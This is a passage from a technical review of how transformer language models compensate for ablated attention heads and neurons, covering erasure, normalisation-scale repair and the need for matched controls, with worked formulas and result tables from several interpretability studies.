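Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Most of the components were individual neurons or directions within attention heads and MLPs. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three doses and used it to predict the results at two doses in between. These predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. They also tested indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes.

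They conclude that compensation is the removal of opposition that was already present in the intact model. This agrees with the arithmetic of anti-erasure and extends it to heads that earlier researchers had described as backups. The intermediate doses are the strongest evidence, because the two endpoints alone would fit a straight line whether or not the effect was linear.

The result may not extend to ordinary text, however. The main experiments covered only a single task and the token that gives the answer. Ahmad and colleagues also chose components whose weights point towards or away from words about truth and falsity, so the proportion with negative slopes may not be typical. The response levels off when the dose goes well beyond −1, and some ablations fall outside the range where the response is linear.

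### Removal from the residual stream

All of these measurements concern a component's effect on the answer. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* instead tracks whether a component's output remains in the residual stream. The researchers studied GELU-4L, a four-layer model with eight heads per layer. If $\mathbf{b}$ is the vector that a component wrote and $\mathbf{a}$ is the stream at some later point, the share of $\mathbf{b}$ still present is

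$$\frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert^2}$$

They call this the projection ratio. It is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if nothing remains along its direction.

The ratio for the output of L0H2, a head in the first layer, stayed at about 1 until the third layer, where the attention heads reduced it to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer consistently wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output and, in the median case, removed 90.7% of it.

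To test whether these six heads were responding to L0H2, the researchers removed L0H2's output from the information the heads read and pass on, but left it in the stream. The ratio after the third layer's heads rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so the erasure depended mostly on the heads reading what L0H2 had written, which directly satisfies the causal condition.

To measure how much this removal distorts direct logit attribution, the researchers compared the direct effects of L0H2 and the six erasing heads on the logit difference between the model's top two tokens. On average across many predictions, the six heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

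Four deliberately chosen prompts show how misleading the direct effect can be. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". L0H2 has a direct effect that favours "bottom" over "top", but this doesn't mean the head uses the prompt to predict the answer. Giving L0H2 unrelated text as input, while leaving the prompt alone, barely changed its direct effect. The head writes something that happens to resemble "bottom" whatever the text is about. Four other heads also had large direct effects on these prompts, but theirs changed a great deal under the same test.

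The erasing heads are just as easy to misread. Judged by their direct effects alone, they seem to suppress "bottom", but they may only be removing L0H2's output from the residual stream. A negative direct effect is therefore weak evidence that a component's function is to make a token less likely. The researchers recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and replacing a component's input as well as reading its output. They found such a clear case for only one head in one small model.

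### Adjacent layers in newer models

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar removal in seven families of open models. For about 100,000 tokens of text, it calculated the cosine between the vectors that each pair of layers adds to the residual stream. Each layer's vector is the sum of its attention and MLP outputs.

In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to write in a direction partly opposite to that of the layer immediately before it, mostly in the first two thirds of the model. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' outputs is about −0.2, and some pairs reach −0.4. Layers further apart mostly write in unrelated or similar directions. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show this pattern.

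A cosine of −0.2 is much further from zero than chance would explain. For random vectors with 4,096 entries, as in Llama 3.1 8B, even −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from zero. But if the two vectors are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the later layer removes only 20% of what the earlier one wrote, compared with 90.7% in GELU-4L.

Adjacent layers read nearly the same stream, so a shared cause could also make them oppose each other. Patrawala and colleagues tested this by scaling one layer's contribution to the next layer's input from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the missing vector's direction, especially early in the model. This is evidence of a causal link, and the roughly linear response resembles the one Ahmad and colleagues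 found.

The opposition is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer responds to small changes along different directions of its input. Among the directions that contribute most to the previous layer's output, many get a response close to −1, so the layer removes nearly all of the change. Another group gets a response of about 0.5, so the layer increases the change by about half. These directions account for only a little over 15% of the variance of the previous layer's output, so most of that output may follow a different pattern.

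MLPs seem to do most of the removing, since their outputs point against those of both the preceding attention heads and the preceding MLP. In OLMo 7B, this pattern was absent after 5% of pretraining but visible after 21%. Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer writes several candidate interpretations of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they haven't tested this.

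These results extend the earlier findings on erasure by showing removal on almost every token, in larger and newer models, without any ablation. They don't confirm that the same mechanism causes the Hydra effect or copy suppression. Patrawala and colleagues measure directions in the residual stream rather than logits, and the opposition they describe is strongest well before the last layers, which is where McGrath and colleagues found erasing MLPs.

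The two exceptions also suggest that a model can have many components that lower the logits of likely tokens without adjacent layers generally opposing each other. GPT-2 shows no general opposition between adjacent layers, yet GPT-2 small contains L10H7. Phi models don't show it either, although Lad and colleagues found a higher density of suppression neurons in them than in GPT-2 or Pythia.

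## Which neurons do the erasing when a head is ablated

The erasure that McGrath and colleagues found in late MLP layers could come from a handful of neurons or from small changes in nearly all of them. Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads and measured how every neuron in the last MLP layer responded. A few neurons often supplied a large share of the repair, and most of these had been lowering the correct token's logit before the ablation. However, some of this pattern comes from how Rushing and Nanda chose the cases and the neurons.

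### One head in Pythia-160M

The first experiment ablates L10H11, head 11 in layer 10 of Pythia-160M, which Rushing and Nanda picked because it shows the effect well. The model has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. In Pythia models, a layer's heads and its MLP read the same input, so the last MLP can respond to heads in layer 10 but not in layer 11. No other component processes L10H11's output before the last MLP reads it.

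The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on text from the Pile, its training dataset, and record each neuron's direct effect on the correct next token.
2. Replace L10H11's output with its output on unrelated text (resample ablation) and record the direct effects again.
3. Keep the 2% of tokens on which the last MLP layer as a whole repairs most.
4. For each of these tokens, find the neuron in that layer whose direct effect rose most.

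On most of these tokens, the top neuron showed anti-erasure, meaning its direct effect was negative in the normal run and less negative after the ablation.

The layer's total direct effect on the correct token, however, was almost always positive in the normal run, and often strongly so. A layer that mostly promotes the correct token can therefore contain erasing neurons that its total effect doesn't reveal. McGrath and colleagues, by contrast, found late MLP layers whose total effect was negative. They tracked the model's most probable token instead of the correct one, which may explain part of the difference. A layer that lowers the probability of an incorrect top prediction can raise the probability of the correct token at the same time.

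### Four heads in four models

In the second experiment, Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in each of four models and again measured the neurons in the last MLP layer.

| Model | Layers | Ablated head | Neurons in the last MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 32 | L30H8 | 11,008 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | L9H11 | 3,072 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | L7H8 | 3,072 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | L17H4 | 4,096 |

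They write that they selected heads with a large average direct effect, although the caption of the results figure describes the heads as random. They used the same heads for all later analysis.

This time they kept the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. They divided each neuron's repair by the head's direct effect and ranked the neurons separately for each token. For each of the top 50 ranks, they counted how often the neuron at that rank repaired 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the head's direct effect.

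In Llama-7B, the top neuron repaired 10% of L30H8's direct effect in over 40% of cases. If all 11,008 neurons had split a complete repair equally, each would have supplied less than 0.01%. Rushing and Nanda report that in many models, a head's direct effect is often significant once it exceeds 1. A tenth of that is 0.1, a modest amount that changes the token's odds by about 10%.

They decided against a single summary statistic because slight changes to the set-up could quickly change it. They report only anecdotally that a few top neurons often accounted for the vast majority of the layer's total repair.

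In all four models, other components lie between the ablated head and the last MLP layer. Pythia-410M has five layers in between. A neuron in the last layer may therefore be responding to a change in those components' outputs after the ablation, which makes it harder to tell what the neuron is erasing. The experiment also leaves out any erasing neurons in the layers between. Ahmad and colleagues point out that direct effects become less reliable further from the output, and think this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers.

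### Many small changes

Neurons outside the top few also respond to the ablation. Rushing and Nanda ranked all the neurons in the layer from most repair to least and added up the absolute changes in their direct effects along the ranking, so neurons that made the loss worse also count towards the total.

In Llama-7B, the roughly 4,000 neurons at the two ends of the ranking accounted for more than 85% of the total change, and those ranked from about 2,000 to 9,000 accounted for the rest. In Pythia-410M, the top 1,000 of the 4,096 neurons accounted for about half of the total. Rushing and Nanda estimate that around 60% of a layer's neurons barely change, and that the changes in the other 40% are mostly small and largely cancel out.

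If the changes in each model all came from one Gaussian centred on zero, the top 1,000 neurons in Pythia-410M would account for about 39% of the total, and the neurons ranked 2,000 to 9,000 in Llama-7B would account for about 34%. The real changes are more concentrated, especially in Llama-7B, but they still involve hundreds or thousands of neurons. The sparse set of anti-erasure neurons is thus only part of the layer's response, and Rushing and Nanda describe these neurons as one mechanism among possibly several.

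The same analysis includes each neuron's median direct effect in the normal run. In GPT-2 small and both Pythia models, the top repairing neurons had negative medians, which fits erasure. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron did. The other top neurons may work more like backups, raising the token's logit further once the head is ablated. They may also erase on some texts but not others, which a median can hide. The evidence for neuron-level erasure is therefore weakest in Llama-7B, the model most like current ones because it is the largest of the four and the only one with gated neurons.

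### How the selection affects the results

The L10H11 experiment selects for large repairs twice, first among tokens and then among neurons. The largest of thousands of values will be large even if they are all noise. If 3,072 neurons each changed by an independent random amount from the same Gaussian distribution, the largest increase would average about 3.5 standard deviations. The size of the top neuron's repair is therefore weak evidence that it has a special role. The four-model experiment avoids the first kind of selection because it chooses tokens by the head's direct effect in the normal run, but it still selects the top neurons for each token.

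Comparing the top neurons with the layer's total can also mislead. Suppose a layer had five neurons, and their direct effects changed by 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.2 after an ablation. The layer's repair is 0.2, yet the first neuron supplies 0.3 and the top three supply 0.6. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that the largest repairs can add up to more than the whole. If a few neurons' repairs match the layer's total, that may just be because the rest of the layer happened not to cancel them.

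The sign of the top neurons' effects is more informative than the size. GeLU activations are never strongly negative, so a GPT-2 or Pythia neuron's direct effect on a token can rise substantially only if the neuron lowers the token and becomes less active, or raises the token and becomes more active. If the ablation pushed activations up and down at random, both kinds of neuron should appear among the top neurons about equally often. In Pythia-160M, most of the top neurons lowered the token and became less active, and selecting neurons for the largest repair wouldn't produce that imbalance by itself.

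An ablation that only made neurons less active would also produce this pattern. If three neurons with direct effects of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.4 each lose half their activation, their direct effects change by −0.3, −0.15 and +0.2. The third neuron now has the largest repair and looks like an anti-erasure neuron, even though it responded in the same way as the other two. A uniform loss of activation can't explain the L10H11 results, because it would have lowered the total direct effect of a layer that promotes the correct token, and Rushing and Nanda kept only tokens on which the layer repaired. An uneven loss could explain them, because on some tokens the suppressing neurons will happen to lose more activation than the promoting ones, and keeping the top 2% of repairs favours those tokens.

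The experiments also cover only five heads in four models, and the neuron with the most repair often differs between texts. The results show that neuron-level anti-erasure occurs, but give little basis for estimating how common it is.

### What a control would need to match

A suitable control would disturb the model by the same amount without removing what the head wrote. On each token, it would add a vector to the residual stream at the same point as the ablation, with the same length as the change the ablation makes but in a random direction. It would then select tokens and neurons by the same rules and divide by the same head's direct effect. If the top neurons repaired as much as before and had negative direct effects as often, the original result would be little evidence that they erase that particular head's output. Rushing and Nanda did not run such a control.

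A random direction may be too weak a control, because later neurons have been trained to respond to the directions that heads write in. A stricter control would use the change that ablating the same head causes at another token, rescaled to match the length of the original change.

Mean ablation would help show which part of the head's output the neurons respond to. Stolfo and colleagues tested how entropy neurons in GPT-2 small respond to induction heads, which continue repeated text by copying what came next the first time. When they made these heads act as if they attended only to the start of the text, most of the entropy neurons became much less active. When they instead replaced the heads' outputs with their averages over the repeated part, the neurons stayed almost as active as before, with one neuron's activation falling only from about 9 to about 8. The neurons were evidently responding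 to a general signal that the text was repeating, and hardly at all to the particular token being copied. The same could be true of some neurons that seem to erase a head's prediction, and resample ablation with unrelated text removes both kinds of information at once.

The selection problem needs a different remedy, which is to choose components on one set of data and measure them on another. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) did this for attention heads, with 1,000 draws of random heads for comparison. The ranking of 144 heads was almost the same on both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974), and the five heads chosen on the first half had much larger effects on the second half than the random heads did. When each token has its own top neuron, the split would have to be between replacement texts, with the neuron chosen using one resample ablation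 and its repair on the same token measured using another.

Ahmad and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their candidates from the weights before any intervention. Of the 54 MLP neurons that could respond to the signal the researchers varied, 49 had a reliably linear response, and 35 of those opposed the signal. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B contributed −2.1 to the correct answer in the normal run, but about +1.1 when the core neurons were given their activations from the opposite statement. In all four models, components tended to respond more strongly the more closely their input weights aligned with the core neurons' output weights. This is good evidence that single neurons can consistently oppose an earlier signal, though only for true-or-false questions and for signals from other neurons.

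### Matched controls in later experiments

Several later experiments control for the size of the disturbance, but none measures individual neurons after ablating a head. The clearest example of such a control comes from image classifiers. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) replaced the output of whole blocks with its average. For comparison, they added the same change with its entries shuffled, which keeps its length but destroys its relation to what the block had computed.

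In the smallest MambaVision model, the shuffled version and the real ablation reduced accuracy by almost the same amount, with an average difference across blocks of less than 0.05 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, a more conventional transformer, the real ablation of one block reduced accuracy by 4.2 points more than the shuffled version. An ablation may therefore mainly measure how sensitive a model is at that point, and comparing it with the shuffled control can show whether it does.

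In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name mover attention heads from GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task and ranked the remaining heads by how much more important each one became. The ranking had a 0.94 chance of placing a known backup head above another head, where guessing would give 0.5. They then searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. When they removed these sets instead, the average chance was only 0.40, which supports the view that the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

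However, their method isn't suited to finding erasure neurons. A neuron that erases a head's output has less to erase once the head is ablated, so its importance falls and it ranks low.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, ran the experiment closest to the missing control. They removed one layer's output from the next MLP's input and measured how much more the MLP then wrote in that output's direction. They call this difference the damping, and compared it with the damping of other vectors. In nine of ten gated models, the MLP damped the previous layer's output within 9% as much as a random direction by their main measure. In all ten, it damped the same layer's output from a different token even more.

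Most of this damping comes from neurons whose gates are closed. Because Swish and GeLU dip slightly below zero, a neuron that reinforces a direction when its gate is open subtracts a little of it when the gate is closed. Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of the curve. The average cosine between adjacent layers' outputs rose from −0.184 to 0.021, whereas the same training with the curve unchanged only raised it to −0.170. This is strong evidence that the opposition between adjacent layers doesn't mainly come from one layer removing particular things the previous layer wrote.

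It also suggests that a neuron in a gated model can appear to erase one head's output specifically, even though it opposes almost any input. In models without gates, the damping comes from active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights, which is closer to what Rushing and Nanda describe. Pythia-160M damps the previous layer's output by 36% on average, but that average covers early and middle layers and excludes the last MLP layer, where L10H11's erasing neurons are. The average also measures damping along directions in the residual stream, so it doesn't show how much of those neurons' effect on the correct token would also occur after a random disturbance.

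## How unevenly models compensate across ordinary text

Neurons that perform erasure in the last MLP layer account for only part of self-repair, and the total amount varies widely from token to token. Earlier researchers had measured self-repair on narrow sets of prompts, such as factual statements, and often ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated single attention heads on text from the Pile.

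### Averages over a million tokens

Each head in Pythia-1B was resample-ablated, one at a time. Over 1 million tokens, the experiment measured the head's direct effect on the correct next token's logit and how much that logit changed after the ablation, then averaged both for each head.

For many heads, including some in the last layer, removing the head lowered the logit by less than the head's direct effect. In a Pythia model, only the final normalisation can compensate for the loss of a last-layer head, because the last MLP doesn't receive that head's output.

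A head does almost nothing on most tokens, so besides averaging over all tokens, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% on which each head's direct effect was highest (20,000 out of 1 million). They repeated this in several model families, using less text for some models. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and differed considerably between heads, even within a layer. They therefore reject simple rules such as "late heads are 70% repaired".

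### The spread from token to token

To see how individual tokens differed from the averages, Rushing and Nanda picked four heads in Pythia-410M and plotted each one's direct effect against the change in the logit for 5,000 tokens.

The model appears to compensate, on average, for the loss of two of the heads, L22H11 and L20H6, but the amount varies widely between tokens. On some tokens the logit falls by nearly the head's whole direct effect, and on others it barely changes. Sometimes the logit rises even though the head had been favouring the token, which means the model overcompensates and predicts that token better without the head.

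The other two, L23H1 and L20H14, show no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. This is more surprising for L20H14, which has a large direct effect on some tokens, than it would be for a head with little direct effect. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may repair the loss of this head almost completely. L23H1 is in the last of the model's 24 layers, so neither later heads nor MLP neurons can explain its scatter.

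McGrath and colleagues had found a poor correlation between direct effects and ablation effects for whole layers. Rushing and Nanda thought that removing a whole layer might be too drastic, and that smaller ablations would give cleaner results. But the results for single heads were also scattered, which is evidence against that explanation. Because they chose the four heads by hand, the plots don't show how typical this much scatter is.

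Some of the scatter comes from how the plots measure the head's direct effect, not from self-repair. They show the direct effect in the normal run as a stand-in for the change in that effect. If the head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit normally and 0.2 with the replacement text, the logit would fall by only 0.3 even if nothing compensated, but the plot would make it look as if the model had repaired 0.2. The formula for self-repair avoids this error because it subtracts the actual change.

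### Why percentages are unreliable

Dividing the self-repair on each token by the head's direct effect and averaging the results is unreliable, because the direct effect is close to zero on most tokens. If it is 0.01 and the logit changes by 0.3 for some other reason, the calculated self-repair is 3,000% of the direct effect. One such token in a hundred adds 30 percentage points to the average. Rushing and Nanda tried this calculation for one source of repair and got values too extreme to interpret.

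Restricting the calculation to tokens with a large direct effect helps, but some percentages are still negative or well above 100. Each token's percentage was therefore also clipped, so that anything below 0% counts as 0% and anything above 100% counts as 100%. Suppose four tokens have repairs of −50%, 10%, 20% and 400%. Their plain average is 95%, and their clipped average is 32.5%. Clipping makes the summary less sensitive to extreme tokens, but it also hides the tokens on which ablation did extra damage and those on which the model overcompensated.

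### Repair by the normalisation scale

At least part of the unevenness arises without any head or neuron responding to the ablation, because the ablation also changes the normalisation scale.

The simplest case is a head in the last layer of a Pythia model, since its output goes straight into the final stream. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the final stream in the normal run, $\Delta\mathbf{c}$ the change in the head's output, and $S$ and $S'$ the scales before and after the ablation. Leaving out the constant $b_t$, the token's logit is $\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{r}/S$ before the ablation. Afterwards it is

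$$\text{logit}' = \frac{\mathbf{u}_t \cdot (\mathbf{r} + \Delta\mathbf{c})}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\right)$$

where $\Delta\text{DE} = \mathbf{u}_t \cdot \Delta\mathbf{c}/S$ is the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale. Subtracting the original logit gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

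The first term is how much the new scale changes the token's original logit. The second is the loss of the head's direct effect, measured at the new scale.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, $S/S'$ is 1.02 and the head's direct effect falls by 0.5. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Self-repair is −0.21 − (−0.5) = 0.29, which means a 2% change in the scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 drop.

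Subtracting $\Delta\text{DE}$ from both sides gives the self-repair directly:

$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\right)$$

The repair therefore depends mostly on the token's total logit, to which every component in the model contributes, and very little on the head's own direct effect. The same small change in scale can produce very different percentages:

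| $S/S'$ | Original logit | Change in direct effect | Change in logit | Self-repair | Share of the loss repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 15 | −2 | −1.74 | 0.26 | 13% |
| 1.02 | 15 | −0.5 | −0.21 | 0.29 | 58% |
| 1.02 | 15 | −0.1 | +0.20 | 0.30 | 298% |
| 1.02 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.41 | 0.09 | 18% |
| 0.98 | 15 | −0.5 | −0.79 | −0.29 | −58% |

In the third row, the logit rises after the ablation because the gain from the smaller scale exceeds the head's small contribution. In the last row, the larger scale makes the loss worse. A plot of these five cases would look noisy, even though one formula produces them all.

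This kind of repair doesn't replace the information the head supplied. A smaller scale widens the gaps between the tokens' logits but doesn't change their order. If the correct token no longer ranks first after the ablation, the smaller scale puts it even further behind the token that does.

### Why ablation usually reduces the scale

Since the scale is proportional to the length of the final stream, $S/S'$ is greater than 1 when the ablation shortens the stream. Removing an output $\mathbf{c}$ from a last-layer head changes the squared length to

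$$\lVert\mathbf{r} - \mathbf{c}\rVert^2 = \lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert^2 - 2\,\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{c} + \lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert^2$$

Suppose the stream has length 100 and the head's output has length 10 and a cosine of 0.25 with the stream. Removing that output reduces the length to $\sqrt{10{,}000 - 500 + 100} \approx 98.0$, which gives a ratio of about 1.02. If we then add another vector of length 10, at right angles to what remains, the length rises to 98.5 and the ratio falls to 1.015. Resample ablation should therefore shorten the stream less than zero ablation, as long as the replacement doesn't point against the rest of the stream.

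Rushing and Nanda think the head's output tends to align with the residual stream because components often promote the same tokens. When a head strongly promotes the correct token, other components probably do too, so selecting tokens with a high direct effect should strengthen the alignment.

One test used L11H2, a last-layer head in Pythia-160M chosen because it shows the effect well. On the 2% of tokens with the highest direct effect, the ratio was greater than 1 in 90.66% of cases under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another last-layer head in the same model, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been increasing it. The choice of ablation mattered less for one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, where all three kinds changed the scale by similar amounts.

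### How much of the repair comes from normalisation

For heads in earlier layers, later components also respond to the ablation. Rushing and Nanda therefore added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, subtracted the total from the self-repair, and attributed the remainder to the scale.

On each head's top 2% of tokens, normalisation restored an average of around 30% of the head's direct effect across many layers and models. This estimate depends on clipping each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, and Rushing and Nanda describe it as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement. The clipped average could mean that normalisation restores about 30% of the direct effect on every token, or that it restores all of it or more on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest.

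The 30% is also a share of the direct effect, although the paper's discussion sometimes describes it as a share of the self-repair. If the model repaired 60% of a head's direct effect in total, and normalisation restored 30% of the direct effect, normalisation would account for half of the repair.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) gives an estimate that doesn't need clipping. For each attention head in GPT-2 small, the researchers subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and recalculated the correct token's logit, letting the normalisation scale change. They compared the result with the usual direct effect, which holds the scale fixed. Later components kept their original outputs in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from normalisation.

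Across 1,000 passages of 512 tokens from a filtered version of the Pile, the average size of this difference was 49% of the average size of the effect with a changing scale (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The difference was zero after the researchers fine-tuned the model to work without LayerNorm. They averaged the two quantities separately instead of dividing them token by token, because they found no consistent ratio between the two. That agrees with the formula above, in which the repair depends on the total logit. The 49% figure ignores signs, so it includes tokens on which the change in scale increased the loss. Removing an output completely is also the intervention most likely to change the scale.

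Normalisation contributes much less under some other interventions. Ahmad and colleagues moved the activations of core neurons towards their values on the opposite statement. For three later neurons, one each in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, a change in scale could explain at most 4.5% of the response. In half the cases, it would have changed the neuron's contribution in the wrong direction. In Gemma and Qwen, strong versions of the intervention lengthened the stream on true statements by adding a large vector instead of deleting one. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation can contribute to repair after deletions and recommend controlling for it there.

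### The replacement text

Compensation also varies with the text that supplies the replacement output. Ahmad and colleagues argue that later components respond consistently to the signal, but that ordinary ablations remove a different amount of it on each prompt. They therefore dispute the conclusion that self-repair is noisy and has no single explanation.

They express the amount as the dose $\lambda$ described earlier, which is 1 for the normal activation and −1 for the activation on the opposite statement. If $m$ is the midpoint between those two activations and $\Delta$ is the opposite activation minus the normal one, setting a neuron to the value $v$ gives a dose of

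$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on one true statement and 1 on the matching false one, and 2.2 and 1.8 on another pair. Both pairs have a midpoint of 2. If the neuron's average over the dataset is 1.8, mean ablation gives a dose of −0.2 on the first true statement, which nearly removes the signal, and −1 on the second, which completely reverses it. A later component with a slope of −0.7 in both cases would then raise its contribution by 0.84 on the first and 1.4 on the second.

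Zero ablation is more extreme, with doses of −2 and −10, far outside the range in which the response was linear. With resample ablation, the dose depends on the text that supplied the replacement activation. If the neuron's activation on that text is 3, the dose on the first statement is 1 and the ablation does nothing.

This shows how a regular response can look irregular. It can't fully explain the spread on the Pile, because Pythia compensates to different degrees for the loss of a last-layer head even though no later component responds to it. It may still explain the spread for earlier heads. Ahmad and colleagues tested mostly true-or-false questions, where each prompt has an obvious opposite. Most ordinary text has no obvious opposite, so the dose of an ablation is hard to define there.

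### Later attention heads and small neuron changes

Later heads can compensate for an ablated head only if they can do something similar on the same text. The clearest examples still come from indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, and the average difference between the logits of the correct and the competing name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct effect of the eight backup heads on this difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backup heads at their normal outputs, the difference fell by a further 0.57.

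Normalisation explains little of this. With the scales fixed at their original values, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

Rushing and Nanda offer a possible explanation for such backups, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a guess at the answer that each layer refines, and several heads can make the same refinement. The earliest of these heads to detect that the refinement is needed makes it, and its output signals to the others that they don't need to. If we ablate that head, the signal is missing and a later head makes the refinement instead.

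As evidence, Rushing and Nanda describe heads that respond to their own output. When they added the output of L21H1 in GPT2-medium back into the stream that the head reads, its direct effect shrank, and adding a larger multiple shrank it further. Other heads respond in the opposite way, and some show a mixture of both. The hypothesis would explain why repair varies between texts, since different texts require different tasks and not every task has a backup head. They call it speculative and note that some heads, including induction heads, did not seem to be repaired.

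The many small changes in MLP neurons described earlier also contribute to this unevenness. If the balance between increases and decreases shifts slightly from one token to the next, the layer's total repair could change noticeably without any change in the few neurons that repair most.

### Measurements in other models

More recent experiments cover larger models, but none described here repeats the token-by-token measurement on ordinary text. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models on indirect object identification. They zero-ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the correct name to lower the direct effect on the difference between the two names' logits by about 0.8. To reach that target, they adjusted the number of heads and, in some models, the strength of the last ablation. They then measured how much of the drop each part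 of the model restored, averaged over 2,000 prompts.

| Model | Direct effect lost | Copy suppression heads | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalisation | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 46% |
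| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 32% |

The three smaller models overcompensated, while the largest two repaired only about a third of the loss. Weaker copy suppression accounted for most of the repair at 410M, whereas other attention heads accounted for nearly all of it at 1B and 1.4B. At 12B, no single source dominated. MLP layers contributed almost nothing or slightly increased the loss in the three smaller models, although larger changes in individual neurons could have cancelled out.

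Normalisation restored at most 15% of the loss, well below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. Some of this gap comes from the choice of measure. A change in scale multiplies the difference between the two names' logits, which is only about 4 to 5 in these models, so rescaling restores less than it would for a single token with a logit of 15.

Opposing changes may also hide some of the repair in large models. At 12B, the other heads' direct effects rose by only 0.07 in total, but the ablation did 0.30 logits more damage when Gupta and colleagues held 34 selected backup heads at their normal outputs. At 1B, a single head supplied most of the positive response. The researchers suggest that a response involving many heads may partly cancel itself out, but they did not test this.

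The table shows that repair varies between models, but it contains only averages over prompts built from 30 templates, so it can't show whether repair varies as much from token to token at 12B as at 410M.

Larger models can lose less than smaller ones after an ablation. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) mean-ablated the five heads with the strongest induction attention in each model and tested the models on repeated blocks of random tokens. The ablation removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of a model's gain from the repetition. The losses were smallest in the larger GPT-2 models, at 4.7% in GPT2-medium and 3.6% in GPT2-large.

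A small loss here isn't necessarily self-repair, because other induction heads may already have been doing the same work before the ablation. The experiment measures the model's performance, not changes in the other heads' outputs. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating one group of 443 of the 1,024 heads removed 97.1% of the gain, while ablating 443 of the remaining heads removed 2.9%. Far more than five heads evidently contribute to induction, at least in that model.

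The evidence of unevenness on ordinary text in a newer model is only indirect. Patrawala and colleagues counted how many pairs of adjacent layers in Llama 3.1 8B opposed each other, meaning that the cosine between their outputs was below −0.1, on 79,000 tokens of the model's own answers to general questions. A newline token had 12.41 such pairs on average, and "sustainability" had 7.63. Numbers, dates and punctuation tended to have more opposing pairs than common English words. On long Wikipedia articles, the count rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding context.

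The amount of opposition therefore depends on both the token and its position, even without an ablation. However, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that most of the opposition between adjacent layers is not a response to the particular content of the previous layer's output, so these counts are weak evidence about how a model would compensate for losing one head.

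## Different erasing neurons as an explanation of uneven compensation

One reason repair is so uneven could be that different neurons do the erasing on different texts. Rushing and Nanda noticed that the same neurons often repair at several places in one prompt, while other neurons may do so in another. They conclude that different neurons are probably responsible for "different forms of erasure", and that this is potentially related to suppression neurons. They say this connection would explain why the same neurons tend to do the repairing within a prompt but not across the whole distribution of text.

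Rushing and Nanda's proposal explains which neurons repair, but not why the amount of repair varies. To explain that, it would also have to claim that some of these neurons erase much more than others, and that on some texts none of them erases anything. Rushing and Nanda don't claim this, and evidence for their proposal isn't automatically evidence for the stronger one.

Gurnee and colleagues had already made a similar connection in one sentence, writing that suppression neurons help explain earlier observations of neurons and MLP layers that suppress the most probable token and contribute to self-repair. Neither paper tests the idea, and Nanda co-wrote both, so the two suggestions aren't independent.

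### The 16% result

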